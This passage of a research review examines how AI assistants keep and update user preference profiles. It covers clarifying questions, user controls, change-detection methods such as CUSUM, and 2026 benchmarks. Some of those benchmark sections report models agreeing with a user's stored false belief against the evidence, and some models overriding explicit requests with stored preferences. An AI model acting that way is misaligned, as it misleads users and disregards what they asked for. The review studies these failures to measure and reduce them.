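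More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that general-purpose reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. But models do respond when told how much a question would burden the user. *LHAW* (2026) compared an agent that could ask a supervisor questions with one whose user was a busy executive, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The agent with the busy user scored 56% on its tasks, compared with 64.9% for the other, but gained more from each question.

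### How people take to being asked

In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people each make three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, with an AI assistant. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. Each participant received one sound answer and two that broke a requirement in the written brief.

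People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better (5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.9) and were more satisfied with it (5.3 against 4.9). They rated the extra effort low, at 2.8 out of 7. They also asked for fewer changes based on their own preferences.

They spent less time checking the answers, though, averaging 55 seconds on each, against 81 seconds for people whom the assistant had not questioned. They accepted more of the sound answers unchanged (76% against 61%), but also more of the faulty ones (52% against 39%). They were more likely to accept a faulty answer when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend a suitable lock that would arrive a week after the deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of answers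 with a fault of this kind, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere.

The experiment can't show whether the questions or the better-fitting answers made people less careful. Either way, a user who has just chosen "meatless" may not check the recipe for peanuts. Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems themselves run extra checks on whatever they have asked about.

### Correcting, pausing and resetting a profile

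Controls let users correct or bypass the profile without waiting for the system to ask. Google's Gemini can draw on a user's email, photos and other apps. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives the example of a parent who has hundreds of photos from a golf course because their son plays. The photos could wrongly suggest that the parent loves golf. The parent can type "I don't like golf", regenerate an answer without personalisation, open a temporary chat that ignores the profile, disconnect the photos, or delete the chat history.

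These controls suit different kinds of departure. Correcting an entry makes sense when it was wrong from the start. A temporary chat, or Spotify's button for excluding a playlist, suits a passing exception or a flatmate using the account.

Woodward is a Google vice president and gives no figures on how well the controls work. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to a spoken correction. Four simulated users spent 99 sessions with an assistant over four months of simulated time, and reacted when it asked too much, asked too little or contacted them unprompted. Assistants then had to choose the behaviour each user wanted. Random choice would have been right 45% of the time. Assistants with no memory were right 50% of the time, as were those with any of three memory systems that search for relevant entries. An assistant that read its whole memory file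 every time reached 59%.

In one case Li and colleagues examined, a user had objected to an unrequested reminder. All four memory systems stored the objection, but the three search-based systems failed to retrieve it at the next decision, and the assistant chose frequent reminders again. When Li and colleagues gave models the right preference directly, the models chose correctly nearly every time. A system therefore needs to both save a correction and supply it to the model whenever it applies.

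Even an accurate profile doesn't guarantee a good result. Chen and colleagues gave agents each user's true preferences, as if the user had corrected every entry, and the best model families still averaged about 50 out of 100.

Users have a harder time judging controls in a recommender. A listener who excludes a sleep playlist can't see what the service would have suggested otherwise, so they can't tell whether the exclusion worked. The company could find out by applying the exclusion for a random half of the listeners who request it and comparing the two groups' later recommendations, though it would have to tell them about the test.

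Controls also help only when users suspect that something is wrong. Illingworth's research tool left out useful papers for months because of a forgotten rule, and the option to edit its memory file didn't help until somebody thought to check the file. A line such as "peer-reviewed papers only, as you asked in March" would have exposed the rule in the first set of results.

### Objections to asking

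Questions are tiring, and an assistant that asked two before every recipe would become a nuisance. Participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues gave low effort ratings, but this only partly answers the concern, because they were paid and answered just six multiple-choice questions in one sitting. The rule already allows for this, since a higher c means fewer questions, but c differs between people and situations. A user may want an assistant to confirm every message to their family and none to their colleagues. Li and colleagues treat how much someone wants to be asked as a preference, and 18 of the 56 preferences they compared differed between work and personal life. The simplest remedy is to let users set the threshold, as LookOut does.

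People may also not know whether they have changed. Someone who has eaten beef twice this month may not know how to answer "Are you still vegetarian?", and may give a wrong answer. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) prove in *CAPTURE* that if an error carries a penalty of 1, asking beats never asking whenever the penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong answer is less than the lowest error rate the system could achieve without asking. With the penalties used earlier, a 20% chance of a wrong answer narrows the range in which asking is better from 10–90% to 30–70%, and a 40% chance eliminates it.

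The assistant can get round this by asking an easier question. Most people can say whether they want meat tonight, even if they can't say what they will want next year. The assistant can then leave the longer-term question open. Hossain and colleagues' system can store a new claim about the user without acting on it, and drops the claim after about two weeks if no further evidence supports it. It also asks at most roughly one question in every twelve interactions.

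Another objection is that a question can reveal an inference the user never wanted anyone to make. If a user stops buying wine and the recipe assistant asks "Are you avoiding alcohol now?", the question reveals, perhaps to someone else who can see the screen, that the assistant has been watching for signs of pregnancy or a drinking problem. Stating the assumption would reveal just as much.

The assistant can avoid this by asking about the dish rather than the person. It could ask "With wine or with stock?", which gets the information it needs and is a question anybody might be asked. If it instead removes wine from every recipe without saying so, it is still acting on the same inference, and the user has no chance to object. If an inference is too intrusive to mention, the assistant shouldn't use it to decide for the user either. Google takes a similar approach to health. Woodward writes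 that Gemini tries not to make assumptions about it unprompted but will discuss it if the user raises it. An allergy the user has disclosed is different, since they presumably mentioned it so that the assistant would bring it up.

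## Whether a system can tell a passing exception from a lasting change

The four responses conflict mainly because systems can rarely tell why a user has departed from the profile. Suppose an assistant could tell that tonight's request for a beef stew recipe was a one-off. People who favour following the request and people who favour trusting the history could agree to supply the recipe and leave the profile alone, and the assistant would have no reason to warn the user or ask a question. If the assistant could tell instead that the user had gone back to eating meat, people who trust the history would have no reason to keep the vegetarian entry, since it would no longer predict what the user eats. A few disagreements would remain, for example over a user who once asked the assistant to hold them to a resolution. But most of the dispute is about what to do while the cause is unknown, so it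 matters how quickly a system can identify it.

The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists whether a system can tell a passing exception from a lasting change as an open question. It contrasts a user trying out a new hobby with an expert who has a settled way of working, and notes that there are no real-world tests of personalisation over long periods.

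### What one, two or three requests prove

The stew example shows how fast evidence can build up, using invented numbers. Suppose there is a 5% chance, before the request arrives, that the user has recently changed for good. A user who has changed asks for meat in 50% of requests, and one who has not asks for it in 2%, so a meat request is 25 times likelier after a change than before it. By Bayes' rule:

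odds of a change after the request = odds before it × 25

The odds of a lasting change start at 5 to 95. One meat request raises them to 125 to 95, a probability of 57%. A second, if it is independent of the first, raises them to 3,125 to 95, or 97%. An assistant that had to decide after the first request would do little better than chance, but it can usually wait for another.

Now suppose the user is giving a dinner party for friends who eat meat, and asks for a pâté, a beef stew and a gravy. If the system treats these as three independent requests, it will put the probability of a lasting change at 99.9%. But if the stew is for the party, the user would ask for the pâté and gravy too, whether or not they had changed. Those two requests therefore add almost no evidence, and the probability should stay near 57%.

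The assistant could count occasions instead of requests, provided it can tell which requests belong to the same occasion. Three requests in one evening probably do. But a parent's visit may last a week, and a trial diet recommended by a doctor may last a month. Three requests for meat in three separate months are therefore much better evidence of a lasting change than three on the same day.

There are few real figures to replace the 5%. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned for the next fortnight, chose six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated these before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events that went ahead, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. If the starting probability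 were 17.5% instead of 5%, one meat request would make a change 84% likely.

That rate depends heavily on how far a rating must move to count as a change. It would be 46% if two points were enough and 7% if four were necessary. It also describes only the weeks around a planned event, and a rating that has moved after two weeks may move back after six. The calculation left out cancelled events, so it does not show how often ratings move that far when the planned event doesn't take place.

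### The cumulative sum test

A system that watches a user for years does not know in advance when a change might come. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, deals with this by keeping a running total of the evidence. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain it in a survey of such methods. Each observation gets a score:

score = ln(probability after a change / probability before a change)

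In the stew example, a meat request scores ln(0.50 / 0.02) = +3.2 and a vegetarian one scores ln(0.50 / 0.98) = −0.7. The test adds each score to the total, but never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score)

The method reports a change when the total reaches a chosen threshold. Without the floor at zero, 48 vegetarian requests would bring the total to −32, and the next ten or so meat requests would only bring it back to zero.

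With a threshold of 5, one meat request raises the total to 3.2. Two vegetarian requests lower it to 1.9, and another meat request then raises it to 5.1, which triggers the alarm. If three vegetarian requests had come between the two meat requests, the total would have reached only 4.4. The table gives the average results for three thresholds, calculated from the invented percentages.

| Threshold | Requests between false alarms | Requests needed to detect a real change |
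|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 2 |
| 5 | About 900 | 4.3 |
| 8 | About 19,000 | 6.7 |

At a threshold of 3, any meat request triggers the alarm, regardless of earlier observations. Higher thresholds make false alarms much rarer but delay detection. Designers cannot avoid this trade-off by finding a better test. Xie and colleagues cite proofs that, for any given rate of false alarms, a slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest possible average delay in the worst case.

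These delays look short because they are measured in requests rather than days. A user who has asked for 48 recipes in three years asks about once every three weeks, so 4.3 requests take more than three months and 6.7 take five months. False alarms also add up across preferences. An assistant tracking 50 such preferences with a threshold of 5 would wrongly report a change about once a year.

The example is also generous, since few people go from 2% meat to 50%. When false alarms are rare, the delay is roughly

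delay ≈ |ln(false-alarm rate)| / average score per observation after the change

With one false alarm per 1,000 requests, the numerator is 6.9. The average score in the example is 1.27, so the delay is about five requests. If the user had instead gone from 10% meat to 30%, the average score would be only 0.15 and the delay about 45 requests, or nearly three years for this cook. Xie and colleagues show the same problem with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in a stream of random numbers. The test took 60 observations to detect it, and halving the threshold to speed it up produced a false alarm long before the shift.

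CUSUM in this form also requires the designer to specify what behaviour will look like after the change. A learned profile can show that a user has been vegetarian, but not whether they will next eat beef every night, eat fish on Fridays or give up gluten.

### Bayesian online changepoint detection

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that learns a person's new habit as requests arrive. It divides their history into runs, within which their habits stay the same, and estimates how long the current run has lasted. It keeps a probability for every possible length and updates them all with each request.

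1. Allow for a change. Each possible run continues with probability 1 − H, and a new one begins with probability H, which the designer chooses.
2. Let each possible run predict the request, using only the data that belong to it.
3. Multiply the probability of each run by the probability it gave to what the user actually asked for, then scale the results to add up to 100%.
4. Add the request to the data of every run and wait for the next one.

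For the stew, let H be 5%, and let the probability of meat within each run be (meat requests so far + 1) / (all requests so far + 2). After a run of 48 vegetarian requests, that probability is 1/50, or 2%. In a new run, with no requests yet, it is 1/2. These are the same figures as before, so the first meat request again gives a 57% probability that a new run has begun.

| Requests after 48 vegetarian ones | Old habit continues | Habit has changed |
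|---|---|---|
| Meat | 43% | 57% |
| Meat, then meat | 4% | 96% |
| Meat, then vegetarian | 66% | 34% |

After two meat requests, the method also estimates when the change began, giving a 90% probability that it began with the first meat request and 6% that it began with the second. The method doesn't have to settle whether a change has happened, because it can average the predictions of all the runs. After a single meat request, this average would give a 40% chance that the next request will also be for meat, so an assistant could offer a mixture of recipes.

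But the result depends on H, and one person's record is usually too short to estimate it. Adams and MacKay tested the method on 4,050 borehole measurements, three years of daily share returns and 111 years of mining disasters. They set the expected gap between changes by hand, using 250 observations for the borehole and share data and 1,000 weeks for the mining data. A cook who makes 16 requests a year would take more than 15 years to make 250 requests.

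The method also assumes that behaviour before a change doesn't help predict behaviour after it. If a designer applied it to a whole profile, the system would discard the user's dislike of coriander as soon as they went back to eating meat. Running the method separately for each preference avoids this, but leaves even fewer observations for each.

### Exceptions that look like changes

Both methods can represent an old habit and a new one, but not an exception. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, found that many traditional methods add extra changes to fit isolated odd values. They address this by limiting the influence of any single observation.

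A user who likes food at 3 on a ten-point scale of spiciness orders a curry rated 10 one evening. Many methods report a change when the squared error of keeping the old estimate exceeds a fixed penalty. Here the squared error is 7 × 7 = 49, so if the penalty is 15, the method reports a change after one curry. If the designer caps the error from any one dinner at 9, the error stays below the penalty and the method keeps the old estimate. A second such dinner in a row raises the total error to 18, so the method reports a change.

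*Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) similarly extends the run-length method so that it can treat an observation as an outlier as well as the start of a new run. Neither remedy would handle the dinner party if it counted each recipe separately. No method can classify the first unusual dinner from the record of dinners alone, because an exception and the first day of a new habit look identical until the record includes another dinner.

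### Measuring the distance between recent and older behaviour

Another approach compares a block of recent behaviour with an older block. Borisyak, Zykov and Noskov (2015), in *Application of Kullback-Leibler divergence for short-term user interest detection*, did this for online shops. They compared the colours, sizes or prices of the items a shopper viewed in one session with those that appear in the shop's traffic generally. Their measure of distance is

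D(P | Q) = sum over all values of P × ln(P / Q)

where P is the share of a value in the session and Q its share in general. The distance is zero when the two match.

The same distance can mean different things depending on how much data it is based on. Suppose meat normally makes up 2% of a user's requests. D is 0.30 whether meat makes up one of the last five requests or ten of the last 50. But a user whose habits haven't changed has about a 10% chance of making at least one meat request in five, and less than one chance in ten million of making ten in 50. Borisyak and colleagues note that shopping sessions usually contain only five to ten events, so the estimates are poor and the threshold has to depend on session length.

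Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory for Adaptive Recommendation under Intent Drift*, used a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They studied a stream of 78 shopping sessions for food, followed by 77 for electronics and 83 for clothing, and compared the product categories in the 20 sessions before and after each switch. The divergence was 1.000 from food to electronics and 0.979 from electronics to clothing.

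One recommender stores recent lessons in one memory and adds only well-supported knowledge to a second, which changes more slowly. It placed the right item in its top five of 20 candidates in 60% of sessions before the switch to electronics, and in 55% some time after it. A version that did not update its memories fell from 57% to 48% immediately after the switch and recovered only to 49%.

Nguyen and colleagues could not follow individual users because the sessions did not carry user identities from one visit to the next. They measured a change in what a stream of shoppers wanted. The divergence was close to its maximum because the sessions were already grouped by category. They calculated the divergence afterwards and did not supply it to the recommender. The measure also needs 20 sessions after a switch, which would take 15 months for the cook with 16 requests a year.

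Some designers therefore avoid a firm decision. Like News Dude, *MATE* (2026) keeps separate short-term and long-term memories and updates them at different speeds, so it can respond to the stew this week without deciding whether it reflects a lasting change.

### A different context with its own habits

A user who cooks meat only when a parent visits has two habits, one for visits and one for the rest of the time. A method that assumes a single habit will keep reporting changes as the parent comes and goes.

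The Bayesian calculation can account for this if the assistant knows the context. Suppose that during a parent's visit, the user asks for meat in 75% of requests, whether or not they have gone back to eating meat. A meat request during a visit is then equally likely either way, so the probability of a change stays at 5%. It is difficult, however, to recognise which circumstances matter.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, tested whether language models can work out which of a user's preferences applies to a new request. They built 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request. In one example, a researcher wants to stress classical methods when writing with Dr Chen and computational methods when writing with Dr Park. A language model simulated the user in each conversation, naming the relevant person, place or tool at the start but revealing the preference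 only gradually, by complaining about the assistant's drafts.

The histories were divided equally into three groups. The first group contained an earlier conversation with the same context and preference. The second also included a different context with the opposite preference, and the third also included an older conversation in which the user had held the opposite preference in the same context.

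None of the ten models did well. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recovered 65% of what the user wanted, and only 49% of what it inferred was correct. When Kim and colleagues gave the models only the earlier conversations that involved the same preference as the new request, its scores rose to 85% and 70%. The other models also improved, mostly by 20 to 30 points on a combined score, so much of the difficulty was finding the relevant conversations. Of 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86% used a preference from the wrong context.

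Most models did best on the histories in which a preference had changed. GPT-4o scored 48 on these and 38 on histories with two conflicting contexts. Kim and colleagues trace the pattern to a tendency to favour recent conversations, which helps here because the current preference appears later than the one it replaced. A model with that tendency could score well without detecting the change, and it would go wrong whenever the most recent conversation belonged to another context.

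Condensing each conversation into a summary helped weaker models a lot but did little for strong ones. It mainly led models to extract more preferences, without making them better at ignoring irrelevant ones. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. But every request in the test named its context, whereas a user who wants a stew recipe may not mention that their mother is coming.

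### Revise, leave alone or keep apart

Recent work on assistants adds an explicit decision before anything reaches the profile. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, frame it as whether each new observation should revise the stored picture of the user, preserve it or be isolated from it. For each type of preference, their system, CORE, estimates how relevant the user's latest message is, how ambiguous it is and how far it conflicts with what is stored. It then takes one of three actions:

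- **Commit:** the message is clear enough to revise the profile, by an amount that depends on the three estimates and on how confident the system already was.
- **Defer:** the message is relevant but unresolved, so the profile stays as it is and the assistant may ask a question.
- **Ignore:** the message is irrelevant, or the user has said that it applies only this once.

When a simulated user clearly announced a lasting change, CORE adopted it at once. It gave the new preference a probability of 58% after the first message and 82% after the third. When the user sounded tentative, CORE adopted the change only after the user confirmed it. A request limited to one task left the old preference in place.

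In a test full of ambiguous and conflicting messages, CORE wrongly added unsupported evidence to the profile 11% of the time, compared with 23% without the three actions. The error rate was 21% when CORE had no established preference to compare a message with, so a good profile helps a system recognise doubtful evidence as well as predict behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this caution may make CORE slow to adapt when a user expresses a real change only weakly. One reason may be that CORE keeps no lasting store of deferred evidence. If a user hints at the same change in March, May and July, CORE could defer each hint without ever adding them up. CUSUM keeps a running total for this purpose. The dialogues used to test CORE average only 13 turns, which is too few to show whether a preference lasts.

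HabitusMem, the system from Lu and colleagues that records the scope and status of each entry, can revise its decision about whether a change is passing or lasting, because it keeps the original conversations and rewrites its list of beliefs whenever the history or the request changes. In their example, when a user orders dinner, the system includes the user's bland diet and the address of the hospital where the user works late. It leaves out the partner's vegetarian preference and a one-time instruction to buy oat milk. If the user kept ordering oat milk, the system could later reread the record and treat it as a habit. This works only while the older conversations still fit into what the system can read.

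### When one mention should be enough

When building user profiles, *PersonaMem-v3* treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible shift in what the user wants. Each explicit action, such as a like, counts for one point, and each implicit one, such as lingering on a post, counts for half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence. A short-term interest, such as one tied to a trip or a medical consultation, needs three points.

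These thresholds suit a social media feed, where each user has more than 4,000 events in 30 days and a single skipped post means little. They are less useful as evidence about how individuals change. To protect privacy, the dataset pools about ten real people with similar interests and draws each artificial user's history from the pool, so an apparent shift may combine the behaviour of several people. Thirty days of data is also too short to distinguish a lasting change from an interest that lasts two months.

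An assistant that applied the same rule to conversation would make serious mistakes. Repetition can make up for weak evidence, but a plain statement is often strong enough on its own. Suppose a user who often asks for bread recipes writes, "I've just been diagnosed with coeliac disease." This contradicts the profile only once, but it is unlikely to be noise. To use invented figures, say one user in 1,000 has recently had such a diagnosis, half of these mention it, and one in 10,000 of the other users writes the same sentence, perhaps for a character in a story. A recently diagnosed user is then 5,000 times as likely as any other user to write the sentence, and a single mention is 83% likely to be true.

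Waiting also does more harm in such cases. A user who has mentioned a husband's death should not have to repeat it twice before the assistant stops suggesting anniversary dinners for two. Many people would say it only once, and some would take the next suggestion as proof that nobody was listening. CORE's rule of committing a clear statement at once fits these cases better than waiting for repeated mentions.

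The argument does not apply to illnesses that a system infers from behaviour, because one click on an article about chemotherapy is far weaker evidence than a user saying plainly that they are ill.

Even when a user says clearly that their husband has died, the assistant has to separate that fact from its effects on the user's behaviour. The death is permanent, but a month of listening to mournful music may be a passing exception. The assistant can record the death immediately and wait for more evidence before changing the user's music preferences in their profile.

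## Whether assistants give way when a request contradicts the profile

An assistant that can't tell whether a user has changed must still answer the request. Under OpenAI's rules, an explicit request should override anything the assistant has inferred about the user. Several research teams measured in 2026 how closely language models follow this principle, and their results seem to conflict. Models nearly always kept to the request in one test, but in another they usually applied a preference that was irrelevant to it.

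### Requests that rule out a preference

*Beyond Preference Following* (Ji, Sun and Lu, 2026) describes PCA-Bench, a set of 64 rewriting tasks. Each task gives a model a short source text and asks for a different kind of text, such as a notice or a reply to a customer. The request contains hard requirements, which every acceptable answer must meet, and soft goals, which make an acceptable answer better. One task asks for a notice that a workshop has moved to Room 6 because of floor repairs in the original room. The notice must include all the practical details and should ideally open with the new room and start time.

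Ji and colleagues paired each task with four preferences, one for each way a preference can relate to a request. GPT-5.6-luna, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each answered with three versions of the profile: the preference alone, the preference among other writing preferences, and all of these plus irrelevant personal details. This produced 576 answers for each kind of preference, which another language model graded.

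| The preference | Example | Result in 576 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is compatible with the request | Both can be satisfied completely | 513 satisfied both |
| Competes with a soft goal | The user likes to read the reason for a move before the details | 406 satisfied both |
| Breaks a hard requirement | The user likes a conversational style but asks for a formal rewrite | 524 kept to the request |
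| Is irrelevant | The preference does not apply to this task | 505 left it out and did the task properly |

In the direct conflicts, 91% of answers followed the request. Only 21 answers were confirmed overrides, meaning they followed the preference and failed the task. DeepSeek produced 19 of these, Gemini two and GPT none. Yet DeepSeek and GPT had followed preferences about equally often (72% and 71%) when the preferences competed only with a soft goal. How readily a model uses a profile therefore doesn't predict whether it will override a request.

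In one override, DeepSeek turned two speakers' words into reported speech although the user had asked for exact quotations. In another, it added a figurative note to an inventory that was supposed to contain only certain fields. A user who checked only the facts would have missed two-thirds of the overrides, because those were faithful to the facts in the source.

A further 24 answers failed the task without following the preference, and 17 of them were Gemini's. Gemini met the requirements in 61 of the 64 tasks when it had no profile, but in only 54 to 57 when it had the fullest profile and a conflicting preference (three answers were unclear). The numbers are small, but they suggest that a profile can interfere with how a model handles a request even when the model does not follow it.

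### The cost of satisfying both

When a preference competed with a soft goal, the damage was harder to see. Ji and colleagues compared answers that met every hard requirement and followed the preference, matching them by task, model and profile version. Average quality on a five-point scale was 4.45 when the preference competed with a soft goal and 4.87 when it was compatible, a difference equivalent to about two in five answers losing a full point.

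The loss depended on what the preference asked for. The table compares successful answers with those the same model wrote without a profile.

| What the preference asked for | Change in quality | Change in naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| A different order | −0.66 | −0.15 |
| A recap | −0.51 | −0.42 |
| A different tone or level of formality | −0.47 | −0.72 |
| More explanation | −0.32 | −0.13 |

A notice that begins with the floor repairs reads naturally and omits nothing, but people on their way to the workshop have to read further to find the room.

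Gemini satisfied both the request and the preference most often, in 77% of answers. But on tasks where all three models succeeded, it also lost the most quality, 0.46 points compared with 0.28 for GPT and 0.29 for DeepSeek.

Success rates can hide other changes too. Adding irrelevant personal details to the profile left the number of successes at 127 out of 170. But 14 answers that had succeeded now failed, and 14 that had failed now succeeded. The number of successful answers graded 4 or below also rose by 19. New successes can explain at most 14 of those, so at least five answers must have succeeded both times and got worse:

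answers that must have got worse ≥ rise in lower-graded successes − new successes

Ji and colleagues prove that this is the strongest conclusion the totals alone can support, provided the calculation uses the grade that gives the largest result. When they compared the answers one by one, they found that 27 of the 113 that succeeded both times had got worse.

Some loss of quality was unavoidable, because the researchers chose these preferences so that no answer could perfectly satisfy both the request and the profile. The quality grader did not see the profile, so the scores measure how well an answer served the request, not how much the user would have liked it. A user who wants reasons first might prefer the lower-graded notice, but the notice is for workshop attendees, who may not share that preference.

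### Preferences that have nothing to do with the request

Feng and colleagues' RPEval, published in January 2026, tests a different skill, which is deciding how much a stored preference should affect an answer. The model is given a preference and a short, open-ended request, such as asking for ideas for a family trip. It should ignore a love of horror films when it plans the trip. It may use a liking for spicy food when it suggests restaurants, though a general answer would also do. It must put a vegetarian's diet first when it orders food for them. The table gives the share of correct choices for each of these three types of case.

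| | Ignore | Optional | Must dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

Three of the four models did worse than chance (one in three) at recognising preferences they should ignore, even though they had been explicitly told to decide whether the preference applied. When they had to write an answer instead of choosing a label, the three larger models left out the irrelevant preference in only 2% to 8% of cases.

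In one example, a user who enjoys lively gatherings at home asks for a Valentine's Day present for a moody cat. Words such as "reunion" and "lively" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without the stored preference. Including it made them much more likely, and the suggestions began to sound like party plans. Feng and colleagues attribute this to language models' general tendency to reuse words from their input.

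The comparison slightly favours people, because Feng and colleagues dropped cases where annotators continued to disagree with the proposed label. These were under 4% of the cases checked, far too few to explain the gap.

Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, ranks possible intentions partly by how this user would have worded each one. It raised the share of correct "ignore" choices to between 50% and 70%. In written answers, the three larger models left out irrelevant preferences 70% to 72% of the time and still handled at least 94% of the useful ones correctly. But the smallest model's success with optional preferences fell from 94% to 78%. The method also needs two calls to the model instead of one.

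RP-Reasoner worked much less well on realistic profiles. When a profile contained several preferences and all were irrelevant, it handled them all correctly in 42% to 63% of cases. When one to three were relevant, it did so in 1% to 4% of cases. Most of its success with longer profiles therefore came from cases where the right response was to ignore every preference.

### Why the two tests disagree

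PCA-Bench confirmed no leakage of irrelevant preferences into the answers, while RPEval found it in most answers. One reason is probably that PCA-Bench requests specify the content and format of the answer, which leaves little for the profile to influence. An RPEval request for trip ideas leaves nearly everything open, as does a request for "a recipe for a hearty stew".

The benchmarks also differ in whether they spell out when a preference applies. PCA-Bench does so for each one, such as wanting the reason first "for room relocation notices", so a model only has to compare that label with the task to discard a preference about another kind of text. In RPEval, the model is told that a user likes lively gatherings and has to work out that this doesn't help in choosing a present for a cat.

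*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that scope matters. Like PCA-Bench, it uses writing tasks, but its preferences have no stated scope. The models wrote to recipients such as tax officials and loan officers on behalf of users who liked jokes, emojis or a nickname. GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences that were unsuitable for the recipient, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%. One loan application greeted the bank's officer as "Financial Wizard", and a letter to an insurance agent was signed "Rambo". The models were older than those in PCA-Bench, so scope may not explain the whole difference in results.

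The models tested in RPEval date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant information. But GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, so newer models aren't always better. The more recent *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memories from one part of a user's life distort answers about another. The median failure rate among 18 models was 53%, and some of the worst cases involved memories of education affecting answers about health. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in October and found failure rates of 30% to 39%, depending on the memory system. A close relative of that model had no confirmed leaks in PCA-Bench, so the age of the models can't fully explain why the results differ.

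PersistBench overstates how common leakage would be in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then tested each combination three times. Ji and colleagues did not select their tasks this way.

Scoring also accounts for part of the gap. PCA-Bench counts a leak only when neither the request nor the source text could justify what the model wrote, and the grader could not decide in 51 of the 576 cases. Even if all 51 were leaks, the rate would be 9%. Features matching the irrelevant preference appeared in 11% to 22% of answers, but also in 19% to 20% of answers written without any profile, so many of these matches must be coincidences, although the grader left some undecided.

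Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time. Researchers could give RPEval's short requests to a current model twice, once with the preferences unchanged and once with a note on when each applies. Until someone runs this test, the good results from PCA-Bench are best taken to apply to detailed requests and carefully scoped preferences. Many of the entries that ChatGPT stores, such as "User likes Nirvana", look more like RPEval's preferences.

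### How irrelevant memories reach the answer

Both tests give the profile directly to the model. Many assistants instead search a store of memories and pass on whatever looks relevant, so they can leave out a memory before it reaches the model. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *OP-Bench* that memory systems often fail to filter out irrelevant memories. Even when a question was unrelated to a user's interests, the systems returned many memories, most of which were not very similar to the question.

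A stricter search would remove some of these, but not the most misleading ones. Hu and colleagues also wrote questions that seem to concern the user's interests but don't. For these questions, one system returned memories about 80% similar in meaning to the question, by a standard measure. A similarity-based search would rank such memories near the top.

The models then paid too much attention to the memories they received. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much a language model draws on each part of its input. After allowing for length, Hu and colleagues found that models gave memories more than twice as much weight as the user's question. High attention doesn't prove that a memory shaped the answer, but the answers did contain a lot of needless personal detail. More sophisticated memory systems tended to make this problem worse. On questions unrelated to the memories, GPT-4o-mini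 scored 78 out of 100 for avoiding such detail when a simple search supplied the memories, and 38 with a more elaborate system that also builds a profile of the user.

### When a stored belief contradicts the evidence

A profile can also contain what a user believes. If a user once mentioned learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and now asks whether it is, the assistant should answer from the evidence. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which the assistant follows the memory instead, a form of sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). Placing a misleading memory before a factual question lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56% to 40% and raised the share of answers that matched the false belief from 24% to 52%.

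With three common memory systems, 61% to 62% of the errors made by Qwen3-8B, a small model, came after the system had found the memory the model needed. The model used that memory badly, so better retrieval would not have prevented most of the errors.

Stronger models do much better when they are given the evidence. In one set of cases, verified evidence contradicts what the user's history suggests, such as when the user's favourite laptop has worse specifications than a rival. When the models could read the whole history, Qwen3-8B answered fewer than 1% of these cases correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 60% correctly. In the tests by Ning and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol reached 99.7% when a simple search supplied the memories.

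But GPT-5.6-sol answered only 74% of plain factual questions correctly with the same kind of search. Ning and colleagues don't give its score without memories, so some of those errors may be unrelated to the profile. MemAdapter, their method for controlling how a model uses memories, raised the score to 80%, which suggests that memories caused at least some of the errors. Perhaps a strong model gives way to contrary evidence it can read, but is more easily swayed by memories when it has to supply the facts itself.

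Removing false memories would not solve the problem either. In a smaller experiment, Ning and colleagues kept only memories that were accurate and relevant, and accuracy still fell from 96% without memories to 77% with them. In their example, an assistant that remembers the user is a cardiologist has good reason to explain a new guideline in technical language, but no reason to agree with the user's choice of treatment when the patient's results favour another.

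### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Yoon and colleagues told models to apply the preferences that suited the task and ignore the rest.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied, before and after | Suitable preferences applied, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% → 13% | 89% → 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% → 41% | 88% → 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% → 14% | 88% → 85% |
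| GPT-5.2 | 41% → 22% | 87% → 87% |

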